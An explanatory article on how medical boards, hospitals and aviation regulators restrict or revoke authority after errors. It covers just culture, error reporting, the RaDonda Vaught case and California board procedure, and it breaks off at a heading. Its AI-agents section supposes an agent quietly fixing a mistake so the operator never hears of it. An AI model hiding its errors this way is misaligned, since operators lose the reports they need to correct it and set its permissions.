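# Withdrawing professional authority after errors, and how to reduce AI agents' permissions after incidents

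## What does it mean to withdraw professional authority, and why can it discourage error reports?

Professional authority is permission to do work that the law or an employer forbids others to do, such as operating on patients or flying passengers. Whoever grants this permission can withdraw all or part of it. Medical boards, hospitals and aviation regulators do this when they doubt that a person can work safely, or when they want to penalise something the person did. They also need doctors and pilots to report errors, many of which nobody else noticed, but a person who expects to lose work over an error has a reason to keep quiet about it. People who run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) now face a version of this problem, since they too must decide what an agent may still do after a damaging mistake.

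### Who grants authority, and how they withdraw it

A hospital doctor in the United States usually works under two permissions. A state medical board grants a licence to practise medicine in that state, and a hospital grants clinical privileges, which allow the doctor to provide specific kinds of care there. So a surgeon can lose the right to do one operation at one hospital and still hold a full licence. Pilots hold a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and an airline pilot also needs an employer to assign them flights. In the United Kingdom, doctors must be on a national register, and tribunals can suspend their registration.

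Withdrawal comes in degrees. Most of the terms in the table follow the North Carolina Medical Board's *Medical board disciplinary terms and concepts* (2022) and the Federation of State Medical Boards' (FSMB) *About Physician Discipline*. The entry on supervision follows *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, guidance from the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database to which US hospitals report restrictions on doctors.

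| Measure | What changes for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The doctor keeps working but must do something, such as take a course or sign up for alcohol monitoring |
| Supervision | The doctor may perform certain procedures only if a colleague (a "proctor") watches or approves them |
| Probation | The board monitors the licence for a set period |
| Restriction to certain tasks | The doctor keeps the licence but may not, for example, prescribe controlled drugs |
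| Suspension | The doctor may not practise, for a fixed time or indefinitely |
| Summary suspension | The doctor must stop at once, before any hearing |
| Voluntary surrender | The doctor gives up the licence, sometimes during an investigation |
| Revocation | The board cancels the licence; in North Carolina it cannot issue a new one for at least two years |

These categories are less distinct than a table suggests. A board can "stay" a suspension, which lets the doctor keep working while meeting the board's terms, so in practice it is a set of conditions backed by the threat of suspension. Surrender is voluntary only in a limited sense, since the North Carolina Medical Board may suggest it, as an alternative to summary suspension, to a doctor it thinks dangerous. The distinction is clearer for supervision. The NPDB guidance counts proctoring as a restriction if the proctor must be present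 or must approve the procedure, because the doctor can no longer act on independent judgment, but not if the proctor only reads the records afterwards.

### Protective restrictions and sanctions

A protective restriction limits someone's authority to prevent harm, whether or not anyone is at fault. If a surgeon's hands begin to shake, the head of department might stop the surgeon from operating that same afternoon, before anyone knows the cause and without anyone having to believe the surgeon did something wrong.

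A sanction is a penalty for culpable conduct. Suppose a pilot knowingly cuts through closed airspace to save ten minutes, and the FAA suspends the pilot's certificate for 90 days. The pilot may be able to fly safely on the first day of the suspension, and gets the certificate back when it ends without having to prove anything.

Both people have lost the right to work, so the name of the measure does not show whether it is punitive or remedial. The condition that ends it is a better guide. Under Order 2150.3C, its enforcement manual, the FAA (2022) uses suspensions of fixed length to punish and deter. It uses indefinite suspensions when it has reason to question a pilot's qualifications but cannot yet determine whether the pilot is qualified, and those last until it can. (The manual calls both kinds "sanctions", one punitive and the other remedial; here the word covers only the punitive kind.)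 The manual also warns against using a penalty where a remedy is needed. A 90-day suspension does not by itself make an incompetent pilot competent.

The manual also classes revocation as remedial, on the ground that the pilot lacks the qualifications to hold a certificate. That reasoning fits a pilot who has failed a flying test twice better than one judged to lack "care, judgment, or responsibility" because of a single act, such as cheating in an exam. The FAA may be right that it is protecting the public from an untrustworthy pilot, but the pilot has still lost the certificate because of one culpable choice. The North Carolina Medical Board's statement that its objective is always patient protection and never punishment is open to similar doubt. Its own example of a negotiated settlement is a reprimand with a $1,000 fine, which can protect patients by deterring doctors, but any punishment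 can do that.

A UK tribunal can restrict a doctor while an investigation is still running, with conditions or a suspension lasting up to 18 months, without making any findings of fact. According to *Decisions on interim orders (Doctors)*, 2025 guidance from the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, the usual ground is a "real and immediate risk" to patients. An order made on that ground is purely protective. But the guidance also allows an interim order where the doctor seems to pose no such risk, if letting the doctor carry on would damage public confidence in the profession. It is hard to say whether that kind of order is protective or punitive, because nobody has found the doctor culpable and no patient appears to be in danger.

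A tribunal that finds a doctor unfit to practise without restriction can suspend them for up to 12 months. The suspension normally starts only after the time for an appeal has run out, but the tribunal can add an immediate suspension to cover the gap. In *The Interaction Between Punitive and Protective Suspension Orders for UK Doctors*, Gallagher, Kaczmarek and Reissner (2026) describe a doctor who received a two-month suspension in June 2022 and appealed. She won, and the High Court restored her to the register in March 2023. By then, the immediate suspension, which was meant to be protective, had kept her off the register for nine months.

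Time in custody before a trial counts towards a prison sentence. English courts have held that whether months of protective suspension count towards the sanction in the same way depends on the purpose of the sanction. Earlier months off the register should count if the sanction is meant to mark the gravity of the misconduct, but they have little or no relevance if it is meant to protect patients, because waiting does not make an unsafe doctor safe. In a dentist's case in 2023, a High Court judge objected to adding one period to the other, calling the result "in effect a punishment for appealing". The Court of Appeal overruled him, holding that the two suspensions serve different purposes and that any unfairness in the total was for Parliament to correct.

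Gallagher and colleagues examined 207 suspensions of doctors from 2020 to 2022 and concluded that the prospect of extra months of suspension does not discourage appeals. Doctors appealed in 4 of the 56 cases with an immediate suspension and in 5 of the 151 without one. The safer reading is that the researchers found no sign of a deterrent but could easily have missed one, because there were only nine appeals.

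Whether people report errors depends on how losing authority feels to the person who loses it. The distinction between protection and punishment can justify a suspension and determine when it should end, but it does not replace the suspended person's lost income.

### Errors that nobody else saw

A nurse draws up ten times the intended dose of a drug, notices at the bedside, throws the syringe away and starts again. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Nothing appears in the patient's chart, and whatever led to the mistake, such as two similar vials side by side in a drawer, is still there for the next nurse, who may not notice the error in time. The hospital can learn about the problem only from the nurse who made the error.

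Near misses can reveal patterns as well as provide individual warnings. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter on why organisations set up reporting systems, points out that minor mishaps and near misses happen often enough for patterns to emerge, whereas serious accidents are too rare to support much statistical analysis.

The aviation industry learned the value of such reports from a crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while descending towards Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same descent too early and narrowly cleared the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots. After the crash, the FAA asked NASA to build one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976, and according to its newsletter,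 *CALLBACK*, its designers wanted it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. It has since collected more than two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured a set of cases from October 2018 in which its reviewers had found harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The systems had missed half of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Near misses are probably captured even less often, because they harm no one.

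Hospitals often defined harm so narrowly that staff did not regard an event as harm, or did not normally record events of that kind. Fear was not the main explanation that hospitals gave, and removing every threat of punishment would not have brought to light the events missed because of these definitions. Institutions under-report too. Hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15 recorded events that they had to report to federal or state authorities, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, though this is a small sample.

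Anyone who relies on such reports also has trouble knowing whether things are improving, because the count can fall when people make fewer errors or when they report fewer of them. When reports to a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, a US industry body, fell during 2025, the foundation offered several positive explanations, including milder weather, better training and safer flying. It cautioned that employees might instead have been taking part less. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, suggested that this could be the likelier reason, because NASA's system was still receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month.

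Reports are not valuable in themselves. Many only describe hazards that an organisation already knows about and finds hard to avoid, as *Motivations for Incident Reporting* concedes, and the money spent on reporting might do more good if it went towards fixing those hazards. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential US study of medical error, called receiving reports "only the first step". Hospitals in the inspector general's review investigated few of the harmful events they did record.

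### The reporting dilemma

A professional who reveals a danger by reporting an error can lose the right to work as a result. Consider a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and cares only about keeping the certificate. If an air traffic controller saw the deviation, the pilot gains little by staying silent, since the FAA will probably hear of it anyway. If nobody saw it, staying silent doesn't put the certificate at risk, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance that a report will lead to a suspension is reason enough not to file one. The threat of losing authority therefore most discourages reports of errors that only the reporter knows about, which the institution has no other way to discover.

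Many pilots and doctors report errors out of duty, or because they do not want a colleague to make the same mistake. But regulators have taken seriously the worry that fear of punishment discourages reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, recounts that the FAA handed its reporting system to NASA because it saw that its own role as enforcer would discourage pilots from trusting the programme.

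Withdrawing authority can discourage error reports even when it is described as protective. A surgeon who reports two bad outcomes in a month and is then barred from operating for six weeks while the hospital investigates is still harmed by the suspension, however kindly the hospital explains it. Colleagues will notice, and in the United States the suspension also goes into the federal National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) once it has lasted more than 30 days. NPDB guidance explicitly includes suspensions labelled "precautionary".

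An institution also cannot promise that nothing will ever follow from a report. If the surgeon's report shows that he or she can no longer operate safely, a hospital that does nothing encourages honesty but endangers the next patient. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into health care, said in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) that aviation had begun by creating a safe haven for people who came forward, and had been slower to hold them accountable for their daily choices. Just culture is a policy meant to do both. It bases the response to an error on the quality of the person's choices (an honest slip, a shortcut whose risk the person did not see, or a conscious disregard of danger) and not on the harm that followed, so that people keep reporting.

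The FAA now takes a similar approach. *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022) attributes some violations to simple mistakes, flawed procedures or fading skills, which the agency prefers to address with training or better procedures. It uses legal enforcement mainly for reckless or intentional violations, unacceptable risks and people who will not correct the problem. One stated aim is an open exchange of safety data. Some programmes also give reporters legal protection against penalties.

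### AI agents and their permissions

An AI agent can edit files, run programs, send messages or move money itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions relies on a person to act on its answers. An agent's permissions are the actions it is technically allowed to take and the resources it is technically allowed to use, with or without human approval. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, sets these permissions. For example, a shop might let an agent read order records, reply to customers and issue refunds of up to $50, but require an employee to approve larger refunds.

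Suppose the agent then sends a hundred refunds to the wrong accounts. The shop could lower the limit, require approval for every refund, cut off access to the payment system or switch the agent off. Each of these is a demotion, meaning that it reduces the agent's permissions or increases the human approval it needs. Each also resembles something in the table above. Required approval is close to working under a proctor, and loss of the payment system is close to losing the right to prescribe. Unlike a suspended doctor, who is forbidden to treat patients but still knows how to, an agent without credentials for the payment system ordinarily cannot pay anyone.

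Two features of the human problem also apply to AI agents. The first is delegated authority. The shop uses an agent so that nobody has to watch every refund, which means it will not see every error. The second is that errors can be hidden. If an agent deletes the wrong file and quietly restores it from a backup, the operator may never hear of this near miss unless the agent mentions it. Software can log an agent's actions far more completely than a hospital can log a nurse's, but somebody still has to read the log and recognise the mistake.

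Other features of the medical case may not apply to AI agents. Doctors hide errors partly out of fear, including fear of losing their livelihood. An agent has no livelihood to lose, and it is an open question whether training can leave it with anything that works like a motive to avoid restriction. A sanction also presupposes that someone chose badly, and it is unclear what would count as an agent knowing about a risk and disregarding it. The people around the agent have more familiar reasons to hide errors. The engineer who gave it access to the payment system could lose their job, and the company that sells it may lose customers by disclosing what it did.

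## How does just culture separate blameless error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness?

Just culture bases the response to an error on the choices behind it, so somebody has to establish and judge those choices. The psychologist James Reason set out a way for investigators to do this in the 1990s, and David Marx developed a simpler one for American hospitals. Both methods reserve punishment for a few cases. Reason (1997) estimated in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame, though he relied on experience and gave no count. He also rejected a blanket amnesty, arguing that workers usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are and lose faith in a disciplinary system that lets them carry on.

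### Reason's decision tree

Reason's method is a series of questions about a single unsafe act. If several acts contributed to an accident, the investigator asks the questions separately about each one.

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised drug or alcohol? If so, a medical reason for taking it reduces the blame.
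3. Was the person knowingly breaking safety procedures? If so, were those procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking good procedures is a "possible reckless violation". If the procedures were bad, the problem lies more with the organisation.
4. Would a comparable person probably have done the same? If not, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. An error that stems from such gaps is largely blameless, and one that does not is a "possible negligent error".
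5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests that the person needs training or counselling.

Reason illustrates the question about drugs with a case from 1975. The co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard "seven five zero zero" as "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew came out of cloud a little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain pulled the plane up in time. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with drugs that cause drowsiness. Reason thought this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for fun.

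The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone who has the same job and similar qualifications and experience, and asks whether the replacement would have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. Reason also suggests asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same error. If they could not, blame is inappropriate.

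Someone can fail the test and still deserve little blame. In 1988, a technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained technician would not have wired it that way, but this technician was largely self-taught, and nobody had trained or supervised him adequately.

Reason was less definite about where punishment should begin. He regarded malicious damage and the dangerous use of alcohol or drugs as plainly unacceptable, but left possible recklessness and negligence in a grey area that needs careful judgment.

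### From four categories to three

Marx (2001) used four categories in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, a primer for hospital executives. Human error meant inadvertently doing something other than what one should have done. Negligence meant failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Recklessness meant consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An intentional rule violation meant knowingly breaking a rule, whether or not doing so seemed risky.

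Marx's categories overlap, as one of his examples shows. A hospital worker draws blood from a patient early in the morning. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright lights annoy the patient, so she turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. A nurse has just left an unlabelled tube there. The worker mistakes it for one of hers and puts her patient's name on it, and the patient later receives the wrong type of blood. Marx classed her conduct as human error, negligence and an intentional violation, though not as recklessness, so a manager deciding how to respond could reach three different answers.

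Marx already doubted that rule-breaking was a good test of blame. One US airline had found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation, usually because a shortcut had become normal and nobody realised how much risk it added. He argued that if an airline punishes every such violation, employees will say they followed the procedure, and the airline will never learn about the shortcut. He found negligence harder to judge, because the threat of punishment may make people take more care but can't deter them from a particular risk they haven't noticed. Experience in aviation persuaded him that letting such people report safely did more good than punishing them.

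By the time of his 2007 interview with PSNet, Marx had reduced the categories to three: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. The new middle category covers a choice that raises risk where the person does not see the risk or wrongly thinks it justified. It takes in most knowing violations and some of what he had called negligence, and the worker with the blood tubes fits it neatly. (A 2019 version of the scheme adds knowingly causing harm and purposely causing harm, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021).)

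ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, guidance from a patient safety organisation, recommends consoling people after human error, coaching them after at-risk behaviour, and considering discipline for recklessness. Coaching here means a conversation, not a first warning, about a risk the person has stopped seeing and what made the shortcut attractive.

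ECRI complains that many organisations treat every knowing breach of policy as reckless. Recklessness depends on whether the person knew about the *risk*, and a nurse can knowingly break a rule while believing that it will do no harm. ECRI adds that at-risk behaviour is often normal within a group and meant to help patients, whereas reckless people usually put their own needs first and know that others don't behave this way. These are useful clues to what someone was thinking, but they aren't proof, because a whole team can know that a practice is dangerous and carry on with it.

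### One wrong drug, three versions

Suppose a nurse means to inject heparin, a blood thinner, but injects insulin. The patient's blood sugar falls dangerously, and the patient spends two days in intensive care before recovering. The ward has a barcode scanner that is supposed to catch such errors.

- **The slip.** The nurse scans the heparin, puts it down to answer a colleague's question, and picks up the similar vial next to it.
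- **The shortcut.** The scanner fails so often that everyone on the ward skips it when busy. The nurse skips it too, and takes the wrong vial.
- **The ignored warning.** The scanner works, and it shows that the vial does not match the prescription. The nurse knows that such warnings are nearly always right and that the wrong drug could kill, but checking would mean leaving work late, so she gives the injection.

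The questions in the table combine Reason's tree with a later algorithm from a hospital group, the University of Maryland Medical System (2020). That algorithm includes a check on whether staff routinely use the procedure the person broke.

| Question | Slip | Shortcut | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she intend harm? | No | No | No |
| Was she impaired by drink, drugs or illness? | No | No | No |
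| Did she knowingly depart from procedure? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the procedure workable and in routine use? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did she disregard a risk that she knew to be substantial and unjustifiable? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a comparable nurse probably have done the same? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Category | Human error | At-risk behaviour | Reckless behaviour |
| Response | Console her and store the vials apart | Coach the whole ward and fix the scanner | Consider discipline |

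Ignoring the warning counts as reckless only because of what the nurse believed. If the scanner had given 30 false alarms that week and she thought this was another, she would still have knowingly ignored a warning, but her behaviour would be at-risk. The ward would also need to fix the scanner. Under the Maryland algorithm, investigators look for system failures whichever category they choose.

### Why the harm should not decide the category

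The patient suffered the same injury in all three versions, yet the responses differ. If the patient died after the slip, but a colleague stopped the nurse who ignored the warning just before the injection, many people would feel that the nurse who made the slip deserved harsher treatment. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out (Marx calls it severity bias). Neither nurse's choices have changed, so under just culture the hospital should still console the nurse who made the slip and consider disciplining the one who ignored the warning.

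Marx's primer describes a points system for medication errors that Parkland Hospital in Dallas had recently stopped using. A nurse received up to 5 points for the type of error and up to 6 each for the class of drug and the way it entered the body. The outcome added 5 points if there was no harm, 25 for a severe injury and 70 for a death. More than 55 points could mean dismissal for gross negligence. The most serious error that harmed nobody scored 22 points, enough for a written warning, while the most trivial error that preceded a death scored well over 70. Marx pointed out that luck could decide whether a nurse was dismissed, so that a drunk nurse might keep her job while a careful one lost his.

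He argues for ignoring the outcome partly because it is fairer, since people control their choices much better than the consequences. He also has practical reasons. Punishment can deter someone from knowingly taking a risk, but it has little effect on someone who never meant to make the mistake. A hospital that reacts only to harm will also overlook recklessness that happened to hurt no one.

The criminal law does not follow this principle consistently. A drunk driver who kills someone faces a much heavier sentence than one who hits a fence, although both made the same choice. Marx accepted that society sometimes needs to punish in this way. A death may also reveal that a shortcut was far more dangerous than anyone had supposed. That is a good reason to fix the system quickly, but it does not show that the person who took the shortcut knew the danger.

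### The RaDonda Vaught case

On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a patient awaiting a scan. She could not find it under Murphey's profile in the automated drug cabinet, so she used the override function, which gives nurses access to other drugs. She typed at least the letters "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it without reading the vial and did not stay to watch Murphey, who died.

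These facts are largely undisputed, as the Court of Appeals of Tennessee noted in *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025), but the authorities drew very different conclusions from them. Tennessee's health department decided in October 2018 that the case merited no further action, then reopened it two months later after a new complaint based on the same facts. In July 2021 the state nursing board revoked Vaught's licence and fined her $3,000. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, as KFF Health News reported in *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). The jury acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide, according to Patient Safety Solutions (2022).

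If each act is judged separately, as Reason advises, selecting vecuronium looks like human error. ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors* explains that the cabinet displayed only generic drug names, so typing "VE" brought up vecuronium rather than Versed, whose generic name is midazolam. A Vanderbilt pharmacist who had testified at the board hearing later wrote that limits programmed into the cabinet's override function could have led a nurse to choose the wrong drug through confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

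Using the override looks more like at-risk behaviour. Vaught described it as common practice, and the hospital apparently did not require a second person to check drugs obtained this way, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Prosecutors nevertheless called the override central to the reckless homicide charge. If her colleagues used it routinely, her use of it is weak evidence that she knew she was taking a grave risk.

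Her failure to read the vial is much harder to classify. The University of Florida (2022) listed the opportunities she missed. She did not confirm the drug at the cabinet or at the bedside. Vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed comes only as a liquid, and the vial's lid was marked "Warning Paralyzing Agent". NewsChannel 5's *Board votes to revoke former Vandy nurse's license* (2021) quotes one member of the nursing board as saying there had been "too many nursing flags".

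The argument that Vaught was reckless is that any trained nurse knows an unchecked injection can kill, so a nurse who skips every check is disregarding a known risk, whatever she believes is in the vial. But Vaught told the board she had become "complacent" and "distracted", KFF Health News reported, and a distracted person often fails to notice a risk at all. She could not have consciously disregarded a warning she never read. She also said she left the patient because another nurse had told her monitoring was unnecessary.

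Of Marx's three categories, at-risk behaviour seems to fit Vaught's conduct best. Reason's tree may lead to a harsher judgement. If a comparable nurse would have read the label at some point, and Vaught's training was adequate, Reason would have called her conduct a possible negligent error.

The verdict suggests that part of the disagreement was never about the facts. By acquitting Vaught of reckless homicide and convicting her of negligent homicide, the jury punished her for failing to see a risk that she should have seen. Under just culture, the usual response to that is coaching. (The conviction for gross neglect complicates this reading, because Marx's primer treats the similar-sounding "gross negligence" as another name for recklessness.)

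Observers also disagreed about how to divide the blame between the nurse and the hospital. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit that works to prevent drug errors, argued in *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* that multiple system failures led to the death and that the jury never fully heard about them. A state investigator testified that Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, but the state sought penalties only against Vaught. Federal inspectors found that the hospital had failed to report the death to the state health department, which the law required, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. Vaught now gives talks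 on hospital safety, and said in one that making people afraid to talk about mistakes "kills them", according to The Star's *She made a fatal medical mistake* (2026).

ISMP said it was shocked that the board revoked her licence, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Tennessee Board of Nursing’s unjust decision to revoke nurse’s license*. But a board can judge a nurse unsafe without judging her reckless, and a nurse who misses so many checks might well be unsafe. If the revocation was meant to protect patients, though, it came very late, three and a half years after the death, and the fine did not directly protect anyone. The Court of Appeals upheld the board's decision in March 2025, but it was reviewing whether the board had acted lawfully and did not have to decide which of Marx's categories applied.

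Outcome bias probably played a part too. If someone had noticed the powder in time, Vaught's choices up to that point would have been the same, but it is hard to imagine anyone prosecuting her.

### Who draws the line?

In *Just Culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that people who look for the right line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour neglect the question of who gets to draw it. In his view, culpability is a judgement made by people with authority, not a property that investigators discover in an act, and those people may have an interest in the answer. For example, a manager who calls a skipped scan reckless may not have to explain why a broken scanner had gone unrepaired.

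Reason proposed putting the question to a "jury" of the person's peers, but peers disagree. According to the minutes of the Tennessee Board of Nursing's *Disciplinary Hearing* (2021), the four board members who heard Vaught's case were all nurses. They voted to revoke her licence, but many other people in the medical profession wrote to the criminal court in her support.

Marx concedes much of Dekker's point. He told PSNet that an organisation's own culture ultimately determines what counts as reckless. Everyone would condemn a surgeon who did not scrub before an operation, but doctors on their rounds cleaned their hands only about half as often as they should, and hospitals tolerated it. When he surveyed hospital staff about a colleague who neglected hand hygiene, their answers were very different depending on whether the colleague was a doctor or a nurse. He recommends that hospitals explain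 the risks, announce which choices they will treat as reckless, and act every time someone makes one, because employees soon notice a bluff. This would give staff fair warning, but managers could still be stricter about nurses' shortcuts than about their own.

Dekker proposes a restorative alternative, in which an organisation asks who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need, rather than which rule someone broke and what penalty fits. Those hurt include the patient, the family and often the clinician. Accountability here means that the clinician gives a full account of what happened and helps repair the damage. Some health organisations have adopted this approach, including Mersey Care, an English mental health trust.

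A restorative approach is attractive when the person is honest and distressed, as most people who injure a patient by accident presumably are. It is less promising for someone who steals patients' painkillers and shows no interest in repairing the harm. An organisation might replace many sanctions with restorative meetings, but it would still need protective restrictions and would still have to decide whether a nurse may give injections tomorrow.

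### Judging what someone knew

To separate at-risk from reckless behaviour, investigators have to establish what a person was aware of at the time. They already know what happened next, and this hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was. A list of missed warnings, like the one in the Vaught case, brings together what a busy person encountered one at a time, among many other things that turned out not to matter.

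Reason's wording of the substitution test partly guards against this, since it directs the investigator to consider events as people perceived them "in real time". Hospitals could go further and give reviewers the facts up to the moment of the error without revealing whether the patient was harmed. That might reduce hindsight bias, although reviewers will guess that something went wrong because they have been asked to review the case.

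The best evidence of what someone knew is usually their own account. A nurse who admits "I saw the warning and thought I could get away with it" exposes herself to discipline, when she could expect sympathy if she claimed not to have seen it. Disciplining only recklessness protects many more honest reports than punishing every violation would, but people who were reckless still have a reason to lie.

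Managers may also classify the same act differently. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, an account of efforts at Fairview Health Services in Minnesota, describes staff frustrated by what they see as inconsistent and irrational decisions by their leaders. Tennessee's health department reversed its own decision in the Vaught case, which it first closed and then reopened. An algorithm ensures that managers ask the same questions in the same order, but the terms "substantial", "unjustifiable" and "comparable" still leave plenty of room for judgment. None of this evidence measures how often managers disagree. A good test would give many managers the same written cases, randomly vary the patient's outcome and the worker's job, and compare the answers.

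### Repeated blameless errors

Suppose a nurse makes a slip every few weeks, and each slip on its own passes the substitution test. She isn't culpable, but the hospital might reasonably worry about her next patient. Reason noted that some people are consistently more absent-minded than others, and that this is unrelated to intelligence, though it is a drawback in a pilot. He thought a history of errors did not make the latest one more blameworthy. That history might still be grounds for training, or for a tactful conversation about a different job.

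Marx warned that the cause of repeated errors may be the task and not the person. If car makers suddenly put the brake and accelerator in different places in different models, good drivers would crash repeatedly. The cause may also be temporary, as when grief or the shock of having just made a serious error makes someone lose concentration. In those cases, he wrote, a hospital may need to move the person to other work for a while, and should not treat this as a punishment. The Maryland algorithm adds a check on whether the person's own choices make the errors more likely. If a nurse keeps coming to work exhausted from a second job, a manager can coach her about that choice.

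Employers can also easily mistake bad luck for incompetence. If 100 equally careful nurses each make an average of one recorded error a year, independently of one another, about eight of them will make three or more in a given year by chance alone. A rule that removed everyone with three errors would remove those eight. Under a US airline's even stricter 1996 policy, which Marx reproduces, two mishaps caused by errors of judgment meant dismissal, even for employees who had reported them within ten minutes. Counting errors also penalises honesty, because a nurse who reports every near miss will have a longer record than a less careful colleague who reports none.

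A hospital can learn more by comparing the nurse with others who do the same tasks, and by watching her work. If she turns out to be unusually error-prone, the hospital can restrict her work to protect patients, as it would for a surgeon whose hands had begun to shake.

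## How do medical boards restrict or revoke a doctor's licence?

A hospital that notices an unusually error-prone nurse can change her duties the same day, but a state medical board often takes years to discipline a doctor. The board rarely sees doctors at work, usually learns of a problem through a complaint, and has to prove its case before it can discipline anyone. Procedures vary between states. The Medical Board of California, which oversees about 155,000 active licences, publishes enough detail to show how a case proceeds from start to finish.

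### From complaint to charges

The Medical Board of California (2025) accepts complaints from anyone, including anonymous ones, and the law requires hospitals, insurers and others to report certain events, such as malpractice settlements. The board received 9,707 complaints in the year to June 2025, of which 6,265 came from members of the public and only 109 from other doctors and professional societies (Medical Board of California, *2024/25 Annual Report*, 2025).

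Staff first check whether the board has jurisdiction. It cannot act on a complaint about a rude receptionist, for example. Staff prioritise complaints about sexual misconduct and about doctors who may be ill, drunk or on drugs. A medical consultant reviews complaints about the quality of care before staff decide whether to investigate. In 2024–25 the complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints and sent 1,012 for investigation.

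Investigators collect medical records, interview witnesses and the doctor, and ask an independent expert whether the care fell below the accepted standard. The expert must also say whether any departure from that standard was simple or extreme. The board can take formal action for gross negligence (an extreme departure), repeated acts of simple negligence, or incompetence (a lack of the necessary knowledge or skill), but not for a single act of simple negligence.

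These categories do not match those of just culture. An expert compares the care with what a competent doctor would have provided, and a departure can be extreme even if the doctor was unaware of any risk. A surgeon who misreads a chart and operates on the wrong knee may have made an honest slip, but an expert could still call it gross negligence. Several small slips can also add up to grounds for discipline. Reason thought that a history of errors did not make the latest one more blameworthy, so discipline of this kind is easier to defend as protecting patients than as punishing the doctor.

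If the evidence looks strong enough, the board refers the case to the state's Attorney General, whose lawyers draft the formal charges, called an "accusation". Details of the complaint stay confidential until then, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement* page. Cases that went through both the board and the Attorney General took an average of 3.1 years in 2025–26, according to the board's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). In most of these cases, the doctor could presumably keep treating patients during that time.

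### Suspending a doctor before the hearing

If three years is too long to wait, the board can ask an administrative law judge for an interim order. The judge can suspend the licence or impose narrower conditions, such as drug tests, supervision of certain procedures or limits on prescribing. Section 11529 of California's Government Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets out what the board has to show to get the order.

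Its sworn statements must establish that the doctor has broken or is about to break the law governing medical practice, or cannot practise safely because of a mental or physical condition. They must also establish that letting the doctor continue will endanger the public. The judge then grants the order on finding two things:

- there is a "reasonable probability" that the board will win the underlying case; and
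- the likely injury to the public without an order outweighs the likely injury to the doctor from having one.

The doctor normally gets at least 15 days' notice of a hearing, and can bring a lawyer and submit evidence. The judge can suspend the licence before hearing from the doctor only if waiting would result in serious injury to the public. A hearing must then follow within 20 days.

This test requires less proof than the board will need later, so a judge can suspend a doctor on evidence that would not justify discipline. California law sets deadlines to compensate. The order lapses if the board does not file charges within 30 days of the end of the interim hearing. A doctor who then asks for a full hearing must get one within another 30 days, unless the doctor agrees to a delay or there is good cause for one. In the UK, an interim order can last 18 months. California's deadlines make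 it harder for delay to turn a protective suspension into a punishment, but they also require the board to have much of its case ready before it asks for an order.

In 2024–25, 56 California doctors' licences came under interim suspension orders or similar emergency restrictions. Half of these cases involved illness or the doctor's own use of drugs or alcohol, and only eight involved gross negligence or incompetence. One reason may be that a surgeon who arrives drunk is an obvious immediate danger to patients, whereas one bad operation is weak evidence that the next will go badly. The board may also be too slow to recognise dangerous incompetence, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

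### How much proof a board needs

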